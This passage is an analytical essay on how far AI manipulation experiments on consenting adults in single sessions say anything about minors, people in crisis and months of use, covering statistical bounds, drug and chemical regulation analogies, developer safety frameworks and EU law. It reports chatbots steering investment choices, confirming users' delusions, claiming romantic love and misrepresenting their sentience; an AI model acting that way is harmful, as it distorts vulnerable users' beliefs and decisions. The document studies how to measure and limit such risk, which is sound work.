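Age at least varies gradually, so adult data might reveal a trend. Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2023), in *Synthesis estimators for transportability with positivity violations by a continuous covariate*, extend the method from traits with two values to traits measured on a continuous scale. Suppose the effect of a manipulative chat were 8 points at age 40, 9 at 30 and 10 at 20. A straight line through these points would give 10.5 at age 15. The line is more believable at 17 than at 12, because an adults-only panel's cut-off at 18 is a legal one and few people change much on that birthday. But adult data can't show whether the trend changes during adolescence.

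Assuming that an effect stays the same in a new group can mean different things, depending on the scale used to measure it. In the Google DeepMind finance experiments, explicit steering raised the share of people who switched sides from 35% with the cards to 65% with the chatbot, a gain of 30 percentage points and an odds ratio of 3.44. Suppose that only 10% of teenagers would switch after reading the cards. If the gain in percentage points carries over, 40% would switch after the chat, but if the odds ratio carries over, only about 28% would. To apply the estimate to teenagers, researchers therefore have to choose a scale and find out how teenagers respond without the chatbot.

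### Different outcomes are not always different effects

Correcting an estimate requires outside information about effects, but much of the evidence that looks relevant is about outcomes. A well-known example is STAR\*D, a large American study of treatment for depression. It recruited adults who were already seeking help at 41 clinics and excluded few of them. In the first stage, everyone took the antidepressant citalopram.

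The study's researchers later checked which of 2,855 patients would have met the usual entry criteria for the trials that drug companies run before seeking approval. Only 635 (22%) would have. The rest had been ill for longer and were more likely to have attempted suicide. Among patients who met the criteria, 34.4% recovered almost completely, compared with 24.7% of the others. Symptoms at least halved in 51.6% of those who met the criteria and 39.1% of those who didn't. The gaps remained after the researchers adjusted for other initial differences between the groups.

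This is good evidence that entry criteria can select people who have better outcomes. It doesn't show that the drug worked better for them, because nobody took a placebo. If 24% of the eligible patients and 15% of the others would have recovered without citalopram, the drug helped about 10% of patients in each group, and the effect measured in the published trials would be right for the excluded patients too.

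The recovery rates are also disputed. *Restoring STAR\*D* criticises the original publications for using a measure of recovery chosen after the fact and for counting patients who should have been excluded. Earlier reanalyses by the same researchers found markedly lower rates. The figures above may therefore be too high, but that alone would not remove the gap between the groups.

The same problem arises across countries. In the Google DeepMind experiments, Akbulut and colleagues compared India with the UK and with the US on four outcomes in each of three domains, and 22 of the 24 comparisons were statistically significant. Between the UK and the US, only 5 of 12 were. In health and public policy, Indian participants were more likely than British or American participants to take action but less likely to strengthen their initial belief, so no single adjustment could turn British results into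 accurate estimates for India.

But these comparisons pool everyone in a country, including the participants, about a third, who only read the cards, so they don't show how much the chat added in each country. The experiments also differed by country. Indian participants discussed Indian policies, such as replacing farm subsidies with cash, and the bonus they could give away was ₹180 instead of £3, which is less at market exchange rates.

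Akbulut and colleagues conclude that results from one place may not generalise to another. This warning is sensible because the experiments give no reason to assume that effects are equal across countries. To check, researchers would have to compare the chat with the cards in each country and then test whether the gaps are the same size. Readers cannot do this themselves because the published counts for each condition combine all three countries. Since it is this hard to tell whether an effect carries over even between groups of adults who took part, there is little basis for applying it to a group that was left out.

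### What drug regulators require

Medicine has long had a version of this problem, because companies test most drugs on adults first but doctors also need to treat children. Regulators sometimes accept adult results as part of the evidence for children, a practice they call paediatric extrapolation. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E11A Guideline on pediatric extrapolation* (2024) sets out how companies should justify it. The US Food and Drug Administration issued the same international guideline as *E11A Pediatric Extrapolation* (2024).

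A company has to compare adults and children on the disease, how the drug and the body act on each other, and the response to treatment. The guideline treats similarity as a matter of degree. The company lists what it knows and doesn't know, then plans studies to fill the gaps. If the similarity is strong, the company may only need to find the dose that gives children the same blood concentration of the drug as adults. If the similarity is weak, it may need a randomised trial in children.

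The table compares the guideline's main requirements with the position in manipulation research.

| What regulators look for | Example from medicine | Manipulation research |
|---|---|---|
| A similar disease | Heart failure has different causes in children, but one form of it is similar at all ages | No agreed account of what makes people manipulable, or how this changes with age |
| A known way of acting | If infants lack the receptor a drug targets, it will not work on them | Facts, fear, flattery and attachment may each work differently |
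| A measurable exposure | Concentration of the drug in the blood | Minutes, turns or sessions, though the model writes different replies to each user |
| A similar response to the same exposure | Some infections and some forms of epilepsy | None of the experiments discussed so far tested a manipulative chatbot on minors |
| A plan to check the assumptions | New data from children | No such plan in the studies discussed so far |

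AI manipulation studies lack a measure of exposure like the concentration of a drug in the blood, which researchers can check with a blood test. A child and an adult with the same concentration have had a comparable exposure, but a teenager and an adult who each chat with a model for ten minutes may have read quite different messages. Researchers could give both groups identical messages, but they would then no longer be testing a model that adapts to the person it is talking to.

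EMA also warns against weak arguments for similarity. Expert opinion is generally not enough unless someone has assessed the evidence behind it. Overlapping confidence intervals are often not enough either, and EMA asks companies to consider how precise the estimates are and how far apart they lie. Small studies have wide intervals, which overlap easily. A manipulation experiment with 20 teenagers and 20 adults could therefore find no significant difference even if the teenagers were twice as susceptible.

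According to the guideline, regulators historically considered extrapolating safety data generally unacceptable. The guideline now allows it where the evidence supports it, but suggests considering extra data from children when, for instance, a drug belongs to a new class or may have age-related side effects. Drug safety is a closer parallel to manipulation than drug benefit is, because a capability estimate measures danger. A company that wrongly extrapolates a low estimate to teenagers may release a manipulative model to them without the protection they need.

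The guideline strongly recommends including adolescents in adult trials, or studying them in parallel, when the two groups are similar enough. But it also requires enough prospect of clinical benefit to justify the risk to a child, and being manipulated has no clinical benefit. Wanting to spare children an experiment is a good reason to look for alternatives, but it doesn't make adult data more informative about children.

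### From one session to twenty

Long-term use is a treatment that single-session studies don't include. *Study designs for extending causal inferences from a randomized trial* requires a second kind of positivity: every kind of participant must have some chance of receiving each treatment of interest. Nobody in a single-session experiment can receive twenty sessions, so even if researchers recruited the right mix of teenagers, lonely people and everyone else, they would have no data on twenty sessions to reweight.

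Suppose that one session with a manipulative chatbot causes 10% of people to change sides. The table shows what twenty sessions would do under four assumptions.

| Assumption | After 1 session | After 2 | After 5 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later sessions add nothing | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Only a fifth of people can be tipped, with a 50% chance each session | 10% | 15% | 19% | 20% |
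| Each session tips 10% of those not yet tipped, but 30% of tipped people change back before the next one | 10% | 16% | 24% | 27% |
| Each session independently tips 10% of those not yet tipped, permanently | 10% | 19% | 41% | 88% |

The last figure comes from 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, since a person has a 90% chance of resisting each session. All four assumptions fit the single-session result exactly, so that result cannot show which is right, however many people took part. The share on the chatbot's side after twenty sessions may even be below 10%, if people gradually learn to distrust it and some of those it persuaded change back.

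A follow-up survey helps only to distinguish the last two rows, because it shows how many people change back. Political opinions seem unlikely to change permanently, since less than half of the effect in the levers study remained after a month. The second row levels off at 20% because someone who resisted the first session may be hard to persuade, and will then probably resist the second too.

Even two sessions would be informative, because a reasonably large experiment could distinguish 10% from 19%. The middle two assumptions, which give 15% and 16%, would still be hard to separate. Telling them apart requires more sessions, and trials with twenty conversations, such as the one by Kirk and colleagues, are long enough to provide the data.

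An estimate may also need correcting for both people and duration. Someone estimating how a month of manipulation would affect teenagers might start with an effect of 8 points for adults after one session, multiply by 1.5 because teenagers seem more susceptible, and double the result for a month of use, which gives 24 points. This assumes that a month doubles the effect in teenagers as well as in adults. The three-week phishing experiment gives reason to doubt that assumption, because the difference between its two age groups changed during the experiment.

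When researchers extrapolate a drug's effects from adults to children, they normally start with data from adults who have taken it for as long as doctors would prescribe it. Most manipulation studies cover only a single session. An estimate for teenagers after a month of AI use therefore has to extrapolate twice, first from one session to many and then from adults to minors. A month-long manipulation trial in adults would replace the first extrapolation with data.

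## How wide are the bounds, and what can be concluded from them?

If researchers can't correct an estimate for the people their study left out, they can still calculate how much including those people could change it. This gives them bounds, the lowest and highest values of the effect that the data and stated assumptions allow. Whether the bounds are narrow enough to be useful depends on which effect the researchers want to estimate.

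### Three different effects

An election regulator probably wants to know how strongly a chatbot manipulates users on average, because an election adds up everyone's votes. A charity that runs a helpline for teenagers wants to know the effect on teenagers, whom the experiments excluded. A bank's fraud team wants to know the strongest effect under any realistic condition, since a fraudster can choose the victim, the tactics and how many weeks to keep talking.

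A positive result in tested adults is a lower bound on the strongest effect. If a chatbot moved them by 10 points, the strongest effect is at least 10, because one condition has already produced that much. Sampling error weakens the claim a little, so if the 95% confidence interval runs from 6 to 14 points, "at least 6" is safer than "at least 10". The claim also assumes that the experiment was realistic and that participants didn't change their answers to please the researchers.

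A team that reports only the largest of many results is likely to overstate the effect. Suppose it makes 24 comparisons, the true effect is 5 points in all of them, and each estimate has a standard error of 3 points. Chance will typically push the highest estimate to about 11 points. The team should repeat the condition that produced it with new participants before treating the result as a lower bound.

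A null result gives no upper bound on the strongest effect, because a different topic or tactic may work. When Akbulut and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro a goal but no manipulative tactics, it did no better than the cards at changing beliefs about food supplements. With the same kind of instructions, it tripled the odds that people would switch investment funds, so anyone who had run only the health experiments would have badly underestimated the model's influence.

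The usual statistical conventions make a null result even less reassuring. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) points out that medical trials usually accept a 5% chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist but a 10% to 20% chance of missing a real one, and that the theory of hypothesis testing doesn't justify these figures. In a test for a dangerous ability, missing a real effect is probably the worse mistake, so a developer might reasonably want the opposite balance.

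### How far can the excluded group move the average?

In an invented example, 50% of tested adults choose a harmful option after a neutral chat and 60% choose it after a chat with a manipulative AI, so the effect is 10 percentage points. People like the tested adults make up 85% of users. The study excluded the other 15%, for instance because they are minors. The average effect over all users is then

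Δ<sub>all</sub> = 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × Δ<sub>excluded</sub>

The study contains no information about Δ<sub>excluded</sub>, but it must lie between −100 and 100 points. It would be 100 if nobody in the excluded group chose the harmful option after the neutral chat and everybody did after the manipulative one, and −100 if the reverse were true. The average over all users therefore lies between 8.5 − 15 = −6.5 points and 8.5 + 15 = 23.5 points.

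Manski, an economist who has worked on such bounds since 1989, calls this an identification problem, meaning one that a larger sample can't solve. Increasing each condition from 1,000 adults to a million would reduce what sampling error adds at each end of the range from almost 4 points to practically nothing, but the range would still be 30 points wide.

Only assumptions or new data about the excluded group can narrow the bounds. The review *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends adding assumptions one at a time and reporting how much each one narrows the bounds. Each row of the table keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

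| Assumption added | Effect in the excluded group (points) | Average effect over all users (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −100 to 100 | −6.5 to 23.5 |
| Half the group would choose harmfully without the AI | −50 to 50 | 1 to 16 |
| The AI doesn't make harmful choices rarer in the group | 0 to 50 | 8.5 to 16 |
| The AI affects the group at least as much as it affects tested adults | 10 to 50 | 10 to 16 |

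The assumption about what people would do without the AI narrows the bounds the most. If half of them would choose the harmful option anyway, only the other half can change for the worse, so the effect can't exceed 50 percentage points. Researchers could check this assumption without manipulating anyone.

We can be less sure that the AI doesn't make harmful choices rarer. Pressure from a chatbot can put people off, and in one of the Google DeepMind health conditions, the chat strengthened people's existing preferences less often than the cards did. The general problem is that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger, which Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

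Some statisticians have found worst-case bounds too wide to be useful. William Cochran helped propose a version for surveys in the 1950s but later played it down for this reason. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) similarly complains that such bounds often include zero. Manski replies that researchers should acknowledge wide bounds, and he criticises those who switch to a question they can answer precisely but nobody needs answered. In manipulation research, that switch would mean reporting a precise figure for paid adults and leaving readers to treat it as the figure for everyone.

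Publishing only the bounds would also be a mistake. A range of −6.5 to 23.5 points makes it look as if the experiment found nothing, when it found a clear effect in people who represent 85% of users. *Instrumental Variables* (2014) argues for reporting both the estimate for the group that researchers could study and the bounds for everyone. Readers can then see how much of the uncertainty comes from the people left out.

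### Are they at least as susceptible?

The common warning that adult figures understate the danger relies on the assumption in the last row of the table. If that assumption holds, the true average is at least the 10 points measured in adults.

The evidence for this assumption is mixed. Children repeated the wrong answers of robots that had no detectable effect on adults, but Replika users with more psychological vulnerabilities reported no larger effects than other users. Neither experiment tested a manipulative chatbot, so the assumption is plausible for minors and little more than a guess for people in crisis.

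The assumption that the AI moves excluded people at least as much as tested adults can also be false for an excluded group on average, even if it is true for most of the group's members. Suppose two-thirds of the group are teenagers, whom the AI moves by 12 points, and a third are adults so withdrawn that it moves them by only 3. The group's average effect is then 9 points, slightly less than in tested adults.

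A ceiling can make the assumption false even if everyone in the excluded group is easy to manipulate. If 95% of the group would choose the harmful option without any AI, the AI can raise that share by at most 5 percentage points. People with a gambling addiction might be in this position if the harmful option is to place a bet, so the chatbot would add little to the great danger they already face.

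If 90% of the group would choose harmfully without the AI, the AI can raise that rate by at most 10 points, so the average effect over all users can't exceed 10 points either. The adult figure would then match or overstate the average. If only 10% would choose harmfully without the AI, the effect on the group could be as high as 90 points and the average over all users as high as 22, so the adult figure could understate the average.

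The choice of scale also matters again when a group starts near the ceiling. Going from 50% to 60% multiplies the odds of a harmful choice by 1.5, but the same odds ratio raises a group that starts at 95% only to 96.6%. The bounds in the table are valid only if the "at least as much" assumption holds in percentage points.

### How much more susceptible would they have to be?

A company may not need to know the effect in the excluded group if it only has to decide whether the average exceeds some limit. Lu and Basu (2024), in *Addressing Positivity Violations in Extending Inference to a Target Population*, propose using a sensitivity factor, *k*, an assumed ratio between the effect in people the study left out and the effect in people it represents well. In the example, the average becomes

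Δ<sub>all</sub> = (0.85 + 0.15*k*) × 10

If the company has decided to act once the average reaches 12 points, it can solve for the *k* that gives that average. The answer is about 2.3, meaning an effect of about 23 points in the excluded group. Staff can then debate whether minors could plausibly be more than 2.3 times as susceptible as adults, which is easier than agreeing on an exact figure. At present they would have little evidence, because nobody has measured this ratio for manipulative chatbots.

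The answer depends heavily on what share of users the study excluded. If it excluded 30%, a factor of about 1.7 would be enough to reach 12 points. If it excluded 5%, the factor would have to be 5, which is the highest possible value in the example. Half the group would choose harmfully anyway, so the effect can't exceed 50 points.

Lu and Basu tried the method on a trial of two drugs for opioid addiction, in which 74% of patients on methadone and 46% on buprenorphine completed treatment. They wanted to estimate the difference among 166,270 people in an American treatment database. About 90% of these people resembled the trial's participants closely enough for reweighting, which put methadone's advantage at 24.9 percentage points. Another 8% had few counterparts in the trial. The trial had excluded the remaining 2%, who were pregnant or under 18.

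They then let *k* vary from −4 to 4 for everyone outside the 90%. Four times 24.9 is 99.6 points, so this range covers almost every possible effect, and the analysis is nearly a worst-case bound. Methadone's average advantage lies between about 12 and 32 points, so it still came out ahead even at −4. A conclusion about the whole population can therefore hold even when nothing is known about some of its members, provided that there aren't many of them.

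### When the excluded group is very small

Only 92 people in the treatment database were under 18. Even if methadone had the most extreme effect possible on all of them, the average would change by less than a tenth of a point. A doctor can't directly infer from this how methadone would affect a sixteen-year-old patient, because the trial is compatible with any effect on her.

The same would be true of a chatbot study that left out only people in acute crisis. If they make up 0.2% of users and the other figures in the example stay the same, the average effect lies between 9.8 and 10.2 points, with no assumptions about the people left out. A researcher could correctly call that average robust. But the effect among people in crisis, who would number a million on a service with 500 million users, could be anywhere from −100 to 100 points, or from −50 to 50 if half of them would choose harmfully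 anyway.

The average effect also counts every harmful choice equally. Suppose a harmful choice does a hundred times as much damage to someone in crisis, who risks her life, as to another user, who risks £20. If the effect on people in crisis were 50 points, they would suffer about half of all the harm the AI causes, despite being only 0.2% of users. A company that wants to limit total harm therefore can't ignore a group just because it is too small to affect the average much.

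### Acting without an estimate

Toxicologists face a similar difficulty when they set limits for chemicals that nobody will deliberately test on children. They find the highest dose that does no detectable harm to laboratory animals and usually divide it by 100. A factor of ten allows for people being more sensitive than the animals, and another factor of ten for some people being more sensitive than others. Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration proposed the hundredfold margin in 1954.

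Regulators often divide again, by up to ten, if the animals received the chemical for only a short time. American law on pesticide residues in food adds another factor of ten for infants and children, unless reliable data show that a different margin is safe. Suppose animals tolerate 100 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day in a short study. Dividing by the usual 100 gives a limit of 1 milligram. Dividing by ten because the study was short lowers the limit to 0.1, and dividing by another ten for children lowers it to 0.01.

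These last two factors cover short exposure and untested children, which are also gaps in manipulation research. Toxicologists use them as conventions for making decisions when data are missing, without claiming that children are exactly ten times as sensitive as adults.

Critics object that the numbers are arbitrary. A factor of ten may be too small for one chemical and needlessly strict for another, and multiplying several cautious factors can produce an extremely low limit. Defenders can reply that leaving out the factor amounts to setting it to one, which is no better supported. A fixed default also stops a company from arguing for a smaller margin each time, and gives it a reason to collect data that would justify one. Toxicologists replace the defaults when they know enough about how the body absorbs and breaks down a particular chemical.

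The practice has no obvious equivalent for chatbots, because toxicologists divide a dose and conversations have no comparable unit. Multiplying the effect by ten doesn't work either. It would turn the 10 points in the example into 100, when at most 50 are possible if half the group would choose harmfully anyway.

A company could instead act at a lower measured effect. If it considers an effect of 12 points unacceptable in minors and adopts a factor of three, it would add protections for them once the effect in adults reaches 4 points. With a factor of ten, it would have to act at 1.2 points. An experiment would need about 27,000 people in each condition to detect an effect that small reliably. Many ordinary chatbots might also exceed it, in which case the threshold would no longer separate dangerous models from the rest.

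A safety factor also leaves out the downsides of caution. Manski favours a method called minimax regret, which compares the worst mistake each option could lead to. Suppose a company can add a protection that stops all manipulation of minors but makes the chatbot less useful to them, and the company considers that loss as bad as a manipulation effect of 5 points. Without the protection, the effect on minors is somewhere between 0 and 50 points.

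If the company adds the protection and the effect would have been 0, it loses 5 points' worth of usefulness with no benefit. If it leaves the protection out and the effect is 50, the outcome is 45 points worse than it could have been. The method therefore favours adding the protection, because the worst mistake is smaller. If the protection reduced usefulness by 30 points' worth instead, the worst mistake would be 30 points from adding it and 20 from leaving it out, so the method would favour leaving it out.

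This method doesn't require guessing the true effect, which is its main advantage over a sensitivity factor. But someone has to decide how much usefulness to teenagers would justify one harmful choice, and the result also depends on the upper bound. A company that can choose both values can justify almost any decision.

### What developers' thresholds require

Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). Version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026) still describes the threshold as exploratory. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" through its interactions with people in certain high-stakes situations, resulting in additional expected harm on a severe scale.

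Expected harm is closest to the average over all users, but with each change weighted by the damage it does. The threshold does not specify a number of points, so someone has to judge whether a given odds ratio implies severe harm. A commentary on this version, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the framework for still relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

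The wording also covers more than one conversation, which widens the bounds far more than the missing people do. In the example, excluding 15% of users left the average effect between 1 and 16 points, assuming half of those excluded would choose harmfully without the AI. The study has no data on anyone after a month of use. If half of all users would choose harmfully after a month without the AI, the average effect of a month with it could be anywhere from −50 to 50 points. Assuming that repetition never weakens the effect can raise the lower bound, but the phishing experiment in which young adults became harder to fool counts against that assumption.

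Google DeepMind builds some caution into its tests. It tries to give models the extra tools and computing power that a real system might have, so it aims for something close to a model's strongest effect. But the published experiments average over whichever paid adults signed up. The company also sets alert thresholds to warn it that a model may reach the full threshold before the next assessment. It adjusts this safety buffer to the pace of AI progress, whereas a factor for untested users would have to allow for people who may respond differently to the same model.

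Google DeepMind considers a model's risk acceptable for further development and release if the model reaches none of the framework's levels. Concluding that a model is below the manipulation threshold therefore requires an upper bound on its strongest effect, which a study of adults in single sessions can't establish without further assumptions. The same study can give cause for concern much more easily, because a large effect in adults is a lower bound on the strongest effect.

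Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) treats harmful manipulation as one of four areas of severe risk. The experiments by Akbulut and colleagues provide the detail behind the report's results. These experiments support statements about Gemini 3 Pro's effects on consenting adults in one sitting, such as the large effect on investment choices. Any conclusion about the total harm the model could cause also depends on judgements about people who were not studied and about longer use.

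Version 3.1 also introduces a lower tier, called Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. This tier covers weapons of mass destruction and AI research and misalignment, but not manipulation. A model that seriously harmed a small group of users might therefore reach no level. Such a group would then depend on Google's other safety practices, which Google says deal with risks outside the framework.

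Other developers handle manipulation differently. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses harmful manipulation alongside cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction, under the company's own framework. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the capabilities that its Preparedness Framework tracks, and said it would deal with the risk through its rules for how models behave and how customers may use them. Such rules don't produce an estimate of how strongly a model can influence people.

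### What the European rules require

The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives these companies a common standard. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all signed its safety chapter in 2025. The chapter lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must assess, and describes it as strategically distorting beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

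An average over all users is relevant to large populations but much less relevant to individual decision-makers. A manipulator could study a single finance minister or general for months, so the relevant quantity for them is the strongest realistic effect. Under the Code, companies should also leave a safety margin for uncertainty in their assessments. This is the nearest equivalent to the toxicologists' factors, but the Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be or mention a particular allowance for minors.

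Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act concerns the effect on a vulnerable group, or even on a single member of it. It bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if they are designed to materially distort people's behaviour, or do so in practice, in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

A company therefore can't answer a complaint about teenagers by showing that its chatbot has a small average effect on all users. A large effect in adults wouldn't prove a breach either, because it wouldn't show that the system exploited the teenagers' age. The experiments also can't show whether significant harm is likely, because they measure only small losses.

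The article also covers the three groups differently. It clearly covers minors, because age is on its list of vulnerabilities. Loneliness is not on the list, and a court might not count it as a social situation. A person in a brief crisis may fall outside the article unless she has a disability. Article 5(1)(a) might still protect lonely people and people in crisis, because it bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that cause significant harm, whoever the victim is.

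### Which claims does a study of adults support?

According to *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (2018), if every trait that decides who may enter a medical trial also matters for how people respond, researchers must limit their conclusions to people who could have entered. The table similarly limits the conclusions from a well-run study in which adults had one conversation with a chatbot.

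| Claim | Does the study support it? |
|---|---|
| The model can change the beliefs of adults like those tested | Yes, if the result is positive |
| The strongest realistic effect is at least this large | Yes, after allowing for sampling error |
| The average effect of one session on all users is below a set limit | Only if few users are missing, or with a stated assumption about them |
| The model has little effect on minors | No |
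| A month of use has little effect | No |
| The model can't manipulate anyone severely | No |

Developers also use such studies to compare models, but a ranking based on adults may not hold for everyone else, even if both models are tested on the same kind of participants. Suppose an old model moves both adults and minors by 10 points, while a new one moves adults by 8 and minors by 30. The new model would look less manipulative in a study of adults. But if 15% of users are minors, its average effect over all users is 11.3 points, higher than the old model's 10. Jiang and colleagues found that models do differ in how they treat customers who reveal a vulnerability.

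## What can be learned without a manipulation experiment on vulnerable people?

A chatbot company can count the users who mention suicide and check what its model told them without manipulating anyone. Outsiders can learn from sudden changes to a product, from surveys, and from conversations in which a researcher or a language model plays a vulnerable user. This evidence can narrow some of the bounds, mostly by showing how large the missing groups are and how chatbots treat them. It shows much less about how strongly those groups respond.

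### Counting users in crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many people show signs of serious distress while using ChatGPT. The last column of the table is based on an assumed 800 million weekly users, roughly the number ChatGPT had at the time.

| Possible sign | Share of users in a given week | Share of messages | Users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
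| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (also counts suicidal thoughts and implicit signs) | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

One person can show several signs, so the share of users who show at least one is somewhere between 0.15% and 0.37%.

Records like these can supply the share of users a study missed, which is needed to calculate bounds. OpenAI's figure of 0.15% for suicidal planning is close to the 0.2% assumed earlier for people in acute crisis, a share too small to change the average much. If the effect among everyone else were 10 percentage points, the average over all users would be between about 8.4 and 11.4 points even if the true share were ten times OpenAI's figure.

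The share could easily be wrong, because systems that look for something rare produce many false alarms. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 users are planning suicide. A system that finds 8 of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others will flag about 18 people, more than half of them by mistake. The system also can't find people who never mention their plans to a chatbot. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its definitions and methods improve.

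A weekly figure is also hard to convert into a monthly one. The share of users who show signs of suicidal planning over four weeks would be 0.15% if they were the same people every week, and 0.6% if they were different people each week. OpenAI could work out the monthly figure by following accounts over time. It could also show how many of these users are minors by breaking the figures down by age, which it did not do in this publication.

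### What chatbots tell people in distress

Conversation records include the model's replies, so a company can check whether the model treats distressed users differently. OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced replies that fell short of the company's guidelines by 65% to 80% in conversations about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance. It compared the update with a version released that August, so an estimate of how ChatGPT treats people in crisis can go out of date within months. OpenAI wrote the guidelines, and the clinicians who rated replies for the company agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

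Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Anthropic's Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from a week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI. This "disempowerment potential", as they call it, overlaps with manipulation but is broader, since a man who asks Claude to write every text he sends his girlfriend has handed over a decision without anyone manipulating him.

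About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion. In these conversations, Claude mostly agreed with what users already believed and less often invented something. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and under 1% of those about software.

About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for instance in acute crisis. The share of users may be different, because someone who talks to Claude all night may account for many conversations. Disempowerment potential was more common when users were more vulnerable. This could be because Claude treats vulnerable people worse, or because they bring up subjects on which any user would get a worse reply. The ratings also aren't independent, because the same model judged the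 user's vulnerability and Claude's behaviour from the same transcript. A conversation in which Claude confirms a delusion will tend to score high on both vulnerability and disempowerment potential.

Sharma and colleagues checked the classifier against human ratings on a scale of four levels: none, mild, moderate and severe. Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of the human rating, but a classifier that rated every conversation mild would be within one level of every human rating except severe. They warn against treating their rates as precise.

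The records also show some apparent effects on users. In about one conversation in 2,100, the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief, and some of these users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Other users sent messages that Claude had drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret a message don't always come back to tell the chatbot.

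But the records can't show what would have happened without the AI. Suppose a man tells Claude that his neighbours are spying on him, Claude agrees, and he confronts them. Without Claude, he might have confronted them anyway, or he might have gone to a friend who talked him out of it. To estimate Claude's effect, researchers need to know how often people like him confront their neighbours without using Claude, which transcripts can't show.

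These conversations also provide no direct evidence about minors, because Anthropic's terms allow only adult users. Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately, so they couldn't see whether a user's beliefs became more distorted from week to week.

### Studying people who report harm

Other researchers study reports from people who say a chatbot has harmed them or someone they know. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 such reports, 95 of them first-hand. It found delusions in 55% of the reports and suicidal thoughts in 6%. Among the 64 reports that gave a length of use, the median was 12 months, far longer than any experiment discussed so far.

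These percentages come from reports of harm, so they can't be used as rates for chatbot users in general. They also depend on who reports. Loss of insight, meaning that the person no longer recognised the beliefs as a symptom, appeared in 60% of second-hand reports and 22% of first-hand reports. This difference would be expected if people who have lost insight seldom report their own cases.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined chat logs submitted by people who reported harm. In every case, the chatbot had claimed romantic love or close friendship and had misrepresented its sentience or abilities. The evidence would be much stronger if researchers compared these logs with logs from unharmed people who had used the same chatbot for as long. If chatbots make the same claims to most people who use them for a year without coming to harm, the claims can't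 explain why some users become delusional.

### When a company suddenly changes its chatbot

If a company withdraws a chatbot from some users, researchers can compare them with users who keep it. Of these methods, only this one might show how months of use affect minors.

A simple before-and-after comparison isn't enough to show what caused a change. Sharma and colleagues found that disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but it was gradual, and the researchers couldn't attribute it to the models. Users may have become more willing to disclose their problems, or more of the people rating conversations may have been vulnerable.

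In October 2025, the companion app Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by late November. Suppose researchers had measured loneliness on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the change. Among 17-year-old users it fell from 50 to 44, and among 18-year-old users, who kept their access, it fell from 48 to 45. The estimated effect of losing access is the difference between these two changes:

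(44 − 50) − (45 − 48) = −3 points

The 18-year-olds show how loneliness among the 17-year-olds would probably have shifted anyway, perhaps because the holidays were approaching. The estimate is valid only if loneliness would have followed the same trend in both groups without the change. Researchers can partly check this by measuring loneliness in both groups several times beforehand. They also have to keep surveying people who leave the app and make sure that nothing else changed for only one group at the same time.

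The comparison can still understate the effect of stopping if teenagers move to another companion app. Suppose 60% of the 17-year-olds do so and stay just as lonely. An average fall in loneliness of 3 points would then mean a fall of 7.5 points among the 40% who stopped using companion apps. Teenagers who claimed to be adults when they signed up might keep their access, which would also make the effect look smaller.

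Even a perfect comparison would measure the effect of losing the whole product, including any comfort or useful advice it gave. If its manipulation harmed some teenagers while its companionship helped others, the average effect could be zero. Losing a companion may also cause distress that someone who never had one wouldn't feel.

Replika users experienced such a loss in February 2023, when the app's maker removed erotic role-play. De Freitas and other colleagues compared posts on a Reddit forum for Replika users before and after the change. Posts became more negative, and some users mourned their companion as if it had been replaced by someone else. This is good evidence that people had become attached. But people with strong feelings are more likely to post, and the study had no comparison group of similar users who kept the feature. Grief over a chatbot also doesn't show that it had manipulated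 anyone.

A better comparison became possible in March, when the company restored the feature for people who had joined before 1 February. Someone who signed up on 30 January couldn't have known the date would matter, so she was probably much like someone who signed up three days later. Researchers could have compared people on either side of the cut-off, if enough had joined in those few days and news about the app hadn't changed who was signing up. The result would apply to erotic role-play among recent joiners, and might not hold for users who had been attached to their companion for years.

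### Asking teenagers

Florida Atlantic University's *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily* describes Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin's survey of 3,466 Americans aged 13 to 17. Of the 60% who had used a chatbot, about 23% said they had felt manipulated or pressured by one, which is about 14% of everyone surveyed. Nearly a third of users said a chatbot had made them uncomfortable by asking for personal information.

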